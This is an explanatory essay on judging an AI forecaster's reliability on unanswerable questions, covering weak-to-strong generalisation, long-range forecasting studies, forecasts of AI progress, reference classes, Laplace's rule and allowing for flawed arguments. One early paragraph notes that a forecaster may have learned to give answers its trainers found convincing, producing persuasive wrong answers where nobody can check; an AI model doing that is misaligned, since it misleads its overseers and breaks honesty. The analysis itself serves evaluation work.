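Some of the questions an office wants answered will never be settled, such as whether a policy prevented a war. An evaluator can test the forecaster on similar hard questions whose answers somebody knows but the forecaster doesn't. Unpublished results of randomised trials are one source, since they show what a policy caused. The evaluator then measures how accuracy changes as the questions get harder and extends the trend to those nobody can answer.

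Research on easy-to-hard generalisation, in which models are trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones, bears on whether such trends continue. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues got less encouraging results in 2025. They ranked problems by how often a large number of language models had solved them, and found that training at one level of difficulty did not consistently improve performance across the whole range.

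Work on weak-to-strong generalisation asks whether a capable model can learn from a less capable supervisor without copying its mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in 2023, with a weak model in the role of the human supervisor. They measured the share of the gap between the two models that the strong one recovered:

$$\frac{\text{strong model taught by weak} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model taught with true answers} - \text{weak model}}.$$

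A weak model might be right 60% of the time, and a strong model 90% of the time when trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned language tasks from a model at the level of GPT-2, but much less when it learned which chatbot answers people prefer. Because the result depends on the task, an office can't apply a figure from one kind of judgement to another.

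These experiments relied on known answers, which limits what they can show about questions whose answers nobody knows. People often know the answer to a hard question because good evidence eventually turned up, whereas a question may be unanswerable because the evidence doesn't exist. If accuracy falls from 90% to 82% to 74% over three levels of difficulty, a straight-line extrapolation gives 66% at the next, but an unanswerable question may be more than one level harder. A forecaster may also have learned to give answers that its trainers found convincing. Those answers were mostly true where the trainers could check the facts, but the same habit could produce convincing wrong answers on questions that nobody can check. A test with withheld answers would miss this problem unless its questions had also been too hard for the trainers to check.

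## How far human forecasting skill carries into the long run and into AI progress

AI forecasters haven't been in use long enough for anyone to score one on a ten-year forecast. People have made such forecasts for decades, so nearly all the evidence on whether a good short-run record carries over to distant or novel questions comes from human forecasters. According to Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen in 300 days from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. But 300 days is still a short time if the office's event could be decades away.

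### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser describes an attempt to learn from past forecasts of ten years or more, and concludes that very little can be learned from them. Many are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another from that year was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Even when a forecast is precise, the data needed to check it can be missing. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

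Few of the old forecasters stated probabilities, which makes their results hard to judge. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is a good result if they were 50% sure of each, but a poor one if they were 90% sure. There is also seldom a simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster was skilful or just chose easy questions. Forecasters had weak incentives to be accurate, because even the organisers of the best-known exercises had apparently never checked the results. Few studies could show which methods made forecasts more accurate, and it is unclear how far their findings apply elsewhere. The office is in much the same position as Open Philanthropy, whose staff, Muehlhauser notes, write their own forecasts quickly and often imprecisely, including some about events that have never occurred.

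Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting skill avoids most of these problems, but it mainly covers short periods. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified superforecasters, looked one to six months ahead.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

Tetlock and colleagues' study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 is the main exception. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible secessions and border changes. Some forecasters were experts who had worked or written on the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists. The researchers chose events that are uncommon but not extremely rare. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions resolved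 "yes".

| Average Brier score | Experts | Generalists | Stating the overall frequency every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.077 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Experts were clearly better than generalists at forecasting which countries would get nuclear weapons. Both groups were well calibrated, so nearly all of the experts' lead came from resolution, which was 0.046 for them and 0.023 for the generalists. When an expert gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting nuclear weapons, the country did not get them 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. One person wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring that they had nuclear weapons and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

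On borders, the experts had no advantage, although both groups still beat the base rate. The Brier score also worsened faster on borders, by about 0.005 for each extra year, compared with 0.002 for nuclear weapons. Part of this difference is unrelated to skill, because borders changed about twice as often. Even someone who always forecast the exact 25-year frequencies would have scored 0.17 on borders and 0.10 on nuclear weapons.

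Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to these errors and extended them. On that projection, border forecasts become no better than always answering 50% shortly after the 50-year mark, while nuclear experts' forecasts are still better than that after 100 years. But always answering 50% is a low standard, because predicting "no change" is much harder to beat when most events don't happen.

The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and people had about a minute per country. The scale allowed only multiples of 10%, and the instructions were to round very small chances down, so 65% of all answers were zero. The team also chose questions that gave forecasters a fair chance, and the study covered a fairly calm period of history. Only three countries became nuclear powers, and Pakistan's tests alone settled five of the questions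 as "yes". The significance tests count every combination of country and horizon as a separate case, so the experts' lead is probably less certain than the reported p-values indicate.

One finding is easy to use. Averaging many people's forecasts helped at every horizon, and it helped most at 25 years.

### How risk builds up over time

Long-range forecasts require a calculation that short-range ones don't. Someone who sees a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, with the years independent, should put the chance of at least one in a century at

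$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} = 63.4\%.$$

Tetlock and colleagues describe two tempting shortcuts for converting a 1% yearly risk into a risk over a century. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. Their forecasters did neither, but most raised their estimates too slowly as the period got longer. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over five years becomes 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more ended up below the figures this calculation gives. The nuclear experts came closest to it and were also the most accurate.

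The office could run this check on its own forecaster by asking about several deadlines, but it should allow for uncertainty about the yearly risk. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average is 1%, but the risk over a century is half of 86.7%, or 43%. A forecaster that answers 1% for next year and 43% for the century may therefore be consistent.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat. The yearly figures here are the constant risks that would produce each average:

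| Period | Experts | Yearly risk | Generalists | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

No nuclear war had occurred by 2022, so the experts have the better Brier score, 0.01 against the other group's 0.06. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. A single outcome can't show whether the experts judged the risk better or were lucky, since even a yearly risk of 5% leaves a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear war. The experts' record doesn't help with the longer forecasts either, because the two groups almost agree about the next 50 and 100 years.

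For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better. It penalises near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. The forecasters described earlier who said 2% and 0.2% every year had almost identical Brier scores over 49 quiet years and one catastrophe, but their logarithmic scores are 0.098 and 0.126. Until the catastrophe happens, the lower forecast still gets the better logarithmic score.

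### A direct test of short-run accuracy and long-run views

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed to test whether accurate short-run forecasters hold distinctive views about the distant future. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

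Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's, but it was perhaps only slightly better than predicting no change and no better than extending the trend. The institute notes that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

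Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on any of the long-run risks. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, argues that no validated method supports such probabilities. A clear correlation with short-run accuracy would have provided some validation.

The test could easily have missed a weak relationship, though. A score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If three-quarters of the variation in scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that can be distinguished from chance in a sample of 169 people. Questions on which a forecast of "no change" does well also can't show who is good at anticipating a break with the past.

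The AI questions produced the biggest surprises. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
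| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both fields, which made them more accurate about climate technology and less accurate about AI. The office therefore can't assume that a cautious forecaster is reliable without knowing how fast the field is changing.

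### Forecasts of AI progress, 2024 to 2026

The best-known survey of opinion about AI's future is a recurring one of researchers who publish at leading conferences. The December 2024 round invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. Respondents estimated when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A year earlier, the median had been 27 years away, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, so researchers had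 if anything become more cautious.

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem 28 years before the median forecast date. Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe fluid flow. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September 2026. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, after about six weeks of work with Anthropic's AI.

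A median date can make a forecast look worse than it was. A researcher who gave a median of 2054 hadn't necessarily ruled out 2026. A constant chance of a little over 2% a year reaches 50% in 2054, and it comes to between 4% and 5% over the first two years. The median also depends on how analysts process the survey answers. Respondents give pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts must choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

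The wording of the question mattered even more. Portfolio notes that the researchers' median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that neither date deserves much weight.

Other forecasts about the Millennium problems implied an earlier solution but still underestimated the pace. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more and another quarter about 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Todd, a writer on AI who joined that panel, gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer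 2026 gave a 5% chance of one that year.

Low forecasts had been right earlier. For example, the Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa asked in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* whether an AI would do so before July 2025, and the community put the chance at 1%.

The results also show how much a question's wording matters. Both results count as "solve or substantially assist". But Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to operate independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, whereas Alpöge supplied the original strategy for the Riemann proof. The median forecast from the 17 people who had answered that question was December 2035. A question that resolved only when the prize was awarded would stay open for at least two more years, and Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי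 או ה-AI?* reports that the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge qualifies.

Forecasts one year ahead were better. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey of 421 people, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, about where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later compared the forecasts with the outcomes. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, so some starting values changed partway through:

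| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
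| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents were right about FrontierMath, too low on three of the other measures and too high on two. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. That half was no more accurate than those who expected such machines later, so here too, views about the long run had little to do with short-run accuracy.

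Several forecasts of AI progress soon proved too low. In August 2025 Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster progress than most of the expert panel expected. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also expected AI to be able to do software tasks of about three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, a level it reached in April.

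Some forecasts expected AI to progress faster than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions that had been settled by September 2026. Four had failed: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth, a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, came true. The site collects the most prominent predictions, so these results don't show how often fast forecasts fail in general.

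Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 looks too high, but the expectation that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now was right. The forecasts that predicted change too early were mostly about work, and those that predicted it too late were mostly about test scores, although revenue doesn't fit this pattern.

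### Explaining the misses

Todd attributes much of the error to a change of trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued and may even have steepened since. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate by the testing organisation METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The update concludes that the acceleration is five months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario that many readers had considered extreme.

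A change of pace matters more the further ahead the forecast. Suppose an AI milestone requires a ten-billion-fold increase in effective computing power, which includes gains from more efficient methods. That would take 21 years if effective computing power tripled each year, but only ten if it grew tenfold each year. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that used this kind of calculation to predict AI of roughly human ability in the 2050s. Alexander thinks the report got most of its assumptions right but put the date about 20 years too late. A single change of trend can't fully explain forecasting errors, though, if, as he says, top forecasters have underestimated progress every year.

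Todd also admits to misreading benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A related scale, the logarithm of the odds, also allows for the fact that no score can exceed 100%. Here are four ways to extend FrontierMath's progress during 2025 by another nine months, to compare with the actual 94%:

| Score taken for the end of 2024 | Straight line in percentage points | Straight line in log-odds |
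|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% |
| 24% (with o3) | 53% | 55% |

The better scale helps only with the lower starting score. A forecaster who used the more recent figure would have been about 40 points too low on either scale. This explanation is therefore only partial, and it is easy to pick the version that worked once the result is known.

Another possibility is that forecasters put too much weight on "no change". Sempere's suspicion that short-range forecasters learn to expect slow change fits the tournament, where superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to all four AI results. It fits the revenue forecasts less well, because many of those forecasters expected rapid growth and were still too low. According to Epoch AI, many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. They also started from an outdated figure. The median forecast was 3.4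 times that figure, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

The misses may also prove little. Alexander reports that some experts deny there is a problem at all. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20, and the AI questions largely depend on a single factor, the pace of AI progress. If the tournament's four AI results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 2 in 1,000. That would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But if a single cause produced all four, the chance of all four happening could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Those figures favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

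Correlation explains several misses in the same year much better than it explains misses in successive years. People who had been too low in 2022 could see that by 2025 and adjust, and those who answered in summer 2026 knew how the previous forecasts had turned out. They were too low again, which is modest evidence of a real bias but far from conclusive, because the lists of failures leave out forecasts that nobody found surprising, and the one-year survey was wrong in both directions.

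If the office's 40 questions are about AI, the office should count them as one or two independent tests rather than 40, and compare the forecaster's answers with what the recent trend implies on a suitable scale. Replacing the AI forecaster with a panel of superforecasters would probably not remove the bias, since according to Alexander both have made the same mistake. If the questions are about something that changes as slowly as national borders, the office should instead compare the answers with "no change", and want a good reason for any forecast that departs far from it.

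## Setting a probability when no reference class fits

For an event that has never occurred, a forecast of "no change" means a probability of zero, which is too confident to plan around. The office needs another number to compare with its forecaster's answers and to fall back on if it decides not to trust them. Forecasters usually take this number from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. If 12 of the last 100 coalition governments fell within a year, 12% is a sensible first guess for the next one. An event without precedent has no record, so the office has to use the record of events that resemble it in some respects.

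### Several classes instead of one

Every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the data don't show which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Tetlock's example is the possible exit of Greece from the eurozone in 2015, when no country had ever left. An exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. If these happened in 20%, 3% and 1% of comparable cases (invented figures), a forecaster could defend any probability from 1% to 20%.

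The reference class problem remains even if a probability is only a degree of belief. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that people still have to decide which facts should constrain their beliefs, and cites 2007 work in which the philosopher Alan Hájek showed that the problem affects every interpretation of probability. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem across a large number of predictions but can't solve it for a single case. For example, an insurer with a million drivers can find out which groupings predict accidents. The office can do something similar with its 400 resolved questions, but not with the 40.

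The usual working answer is to use several classes, report how far apart they are, and then adjust for what is particular to the case. If the forecaster gives the three classes for Greece weights of 20%, 40% and 40%, the starting point is

$$0.2 \times 20\% + 0.4 \times 3\% + 0.4 \times 1\% = 5.6\%.$$

Suppose the Greek government has started printing a new currency, and the forecaster thinks this is twice as likely if an exit is coming as if it isn't. That doubles the odds, so 5.6% becomes about 11%, and the range of 1–20% becomes 2–33%. The adjustment should use only evidence that the classes leave out. If one of the classes already consists of failed talks, raising the probability because talks have broken down would count that fact twice.

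The weights and the factor of two are both matters of judgement, but other people can see them and argue with them, which they can't do with a bare "11%".

### Laplace's rule of succession

When no class seems close enough, the office can use the time that has passed without the event. The simple forecaster that Dawid described, which looks only at past outcomes, uses a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised. For an event that has not happened in $n$ years, it gives a probability for next year of

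$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

The rule assumes that the event has the same unknown chance $p$ every year, and that before the first year every value of $p$ from 0 to 100% was equally likely. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. After $n$ years without the event, the chance that it happens at least once in the next $t$ years is $t/(n+t+1)$.

The estimate from Laplace's rule depends heavily on when the count starts. Suppose the event is an accident that only a certain industry could cause. If the industry is 10 years old, the rule gives 1/12, or 8.3%, for next year and 48% for the next decade. Counting from the industry's first laboratory experiments 70 years ago gives 1/72, or 1.4%, for next year and 12% for the next decade. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting the count when the event became significantly more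 likely, as nuclear war did once two countries had nuclear weapons, and averaging over several dates if no single one stands out. Averaging over the two dates here gives 4.9% for next year.

The unit of time matters too. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. The other counts ten separate years and gets 10/21, or 48%. They disagree because "every value of $p$ is equally likely" means something different for a decade than for a year. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that gives the same answer in any unit. After a time $T$ without the event, the chance that it happens within a further time $t$ is

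$$\frac{t}{T+t}.$$

This gives 50% for the seismologists. For the industry, it gives 9.1% or 1.4% for next year, depending on the starting date, so it doesn't solve the problem of choosing that date.

A more basic fault is that Laplace's rule gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the first year. For 1950, the first full year in which two countries had nuclear weapons, it would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* traces the fault to the assumption that $p$ is as likely to be between 34.56% and 34.57% as between 0 and 0.01%. Many processes succeed only in rare circumstances, so the range near zero should get more weight.

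The office might also think the event could be impossible, which Laplace's assumption rules out. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a version of the rule that allows for this, as *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* describes. If the office starts with a 50% probability that the event is impossible and otherwise keeps Laplace's assumption, the probability of the event next year falls to $1/(n+2)^2$. That is 0.7% after 10 years and 0.02% after 70. Changing the starting assumption makes the first figure 12 times smaller and the second 72 times smaller than under Laplace's rule, on the same evidence.

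### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to repair the rule by replacing the 50% with a first-year chance taken from reference classes. The subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. If the first-year chance is $1/N$, the chance for the next year after $n$ years of failure is

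$$\frac{1}{N + n/s},$$

where $s$ controls how fast the estimate falls. Davidson mostly used $s = 1$, which gives Laplace's rule when $N = 2$. With $s = 0.1$, a first-year chance of 1/100 would drop to 1/600 after 50 years of failure, although failure for that long was never surprising. With $s = 10$, it would drop only to 1/105.

Starting from a low first-year chance makes the starting date much less important. These are the probabilities of AGI by 2036, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020:

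| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 43% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The count of years without AGI could start in 1956, when AI research became a field, or in about 2000, when researchers could afford roughly as much computing power as a brain has. The choice matters little to someone who always expected AGI to take centuries, because they learn little from a few decades of failure. In the industrial accident example, if the chance of an accident in the first year was 1/100, the chance in the next year is 0.9% if the industry is 10 years old and 0.6% if it is 70, compared with 8.3% and 1.4% under Laplace's rule.

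Most of the uncertainty is now in the first-year chance, which Davidson estimated from four classes:

| Reference class | First-year chance | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
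| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or perhaps 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Mathematical conjectures are the class with the best data but the least like AGI. The data for the most relevant class are weaker because Davidson's 11 examples were all successes, which show little about how often such projects fail. Their median completion time was 75 years. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central estimate.

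Davidson also questioned whether a calendar year is the right unit. If progress depends on research effort, a year with twice as many researchers should count for more. The central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when Davidson counted researchers' working years instead, and to 15% when Davidson used growth in computing power. A weighted mixture, including a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, gave 8%, and other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

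The method is designed to ignore how close researchers are to the goal and how fast they are approaching it, which some people would consider the most important evidence. The 8% is what someone might have believed in 2021 after hearing only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI didn't exist yet. Anyone making the estimate in 2026 knows a great deal about what AI systems can do, and should adjust the figure for that. The method is better suited to questions on which the office has no such evidence.

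Some of the academics who reviewed the report for Davidson also thought a single figure far too precise for such vague inputs. Another pointed out that in this model the chance of success is highest at the start and then declines. If the true chance is low at first and peaks later, the model will be most wrong about the early years, which a forecast for 2036 depends on. Davidson had tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades they agreed with the simpler model to within a factor of two. That is reassuring about the mathematics, but the first-year chance is still a guess.

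### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Any of these numbers could come from faulty reasoning, and so could the forecaster's own answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If $X$ is the event and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters for a decision is

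$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

The last line of reasoning the office has left if the argument fails supplies $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, the fallback. Suppose the forecaster gives an event 90%, the office thinks there is a 30% chance that the forecaster's reasoning tells it nothing about this kind of question, and reference classes suggest 20%. Then

$$0.7 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 69\%.$$

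Now suppose an engineer puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. The office thinks there is a 1% chance that the engineer's argument is flawed, and in that case a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The result is

$$0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000011,$$

or about eleven in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possibility of a flaw, so the engineer's own figure has almost no influence on the answer. The two cases also respond very differently to the fallback:

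| Case | Low fallback | Fallback used above | High fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% forecast | 5% gives 64.5% | 20% gives 69% | 50% gives 78% |
| One-in-a-million risk | 1 in 100,000 gives 1.1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 gives 11 in a million | 1 in 10 gives 1,001 in a million |

A ten-point error in the fallback moves the answer by only three points for the 90% forecast. But for the tiny risk, the answer is nearly proportional to the fallback, which is the number the office knows least about.

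The chance of a flaw is easier to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. Ord and colleagues propose considering the theory, the model and the calculations separately. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

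Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. One safety analysis for a particle collider in New York took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the analysis had mistakenly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, which is a reason to keep the fallback well below 100%.

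*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below $10^{-40}$. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the estimate. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in 10,000, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million, the risk would be one in ten billion, which is $10^{30}$ times the physicist's figure.

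Extra uncertainty can raise or lower a middling probability, but it almost always raises one close to zero, because almost any fallback estimate is higher. Likewise, it almost always lowers a forecast of 99.9%. A second argument can reduce the allowance made for a flaw in the first if the two are independent. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is then only 1 in 10,000. If they share an assumption, one error can undermine both.

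Another objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

When the fallback is this uncertain, the office can work backwards from the decision. Ord and colleagues illustrate this with the Large Hadron Collider, supposing that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw in the safety argument, the collider would be acceptable only if the fallback were below 0.15%. Judging whether someone has made a good case that the fallback is below 0.15% is easier than estimating it from nothing.

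For the 40 questions, suppose the forecaster gives each event 1%. Its results on held-out kinds of question suggest how often its reasoning fails. If it did no better than the base rate on about 30% of those kinds, and reference classes suggest 5%, then each event gets

$$0.7 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 5\% = 2.2\%.$$

A fallback of 2% would give a result of 1.3%, and a fallback of 10% would give 3.7%. The same flaw probably affects all 40 of the office's forecasts, which raises the chance that five or more of the events will happen. That chance is only 0.2% if the events are independent and each has a probability of 2.2%, but it is 1.4% if the reasoning either holds for all the forecasts or fails for all of them.

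### Whether to state a probability at all

Some critics think forecasters shouldn't assign probabilities to certain events at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished October 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue this about human extinction caused by AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement. They find no suitable past cases or theory for AI extinction, so they regard the published probabilities as personal guesses that look like measurements.

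The lack of a reference class can be treated as a matter of degree. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to its chance of landing heads. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which insurers can tolerate. Probabilities are harder to estimate for political events, and harder still for extinction caused by AI. A theory can sometimes replace past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because asteroids obey known physical laws, but nobody has comparable laws for how AI will develop.

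Tetlock defends using reference classes for events that seem unique. The collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring had no exact precedent, but both belong to broader classes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the classes people have proposed for AI extinction, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, are no help in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

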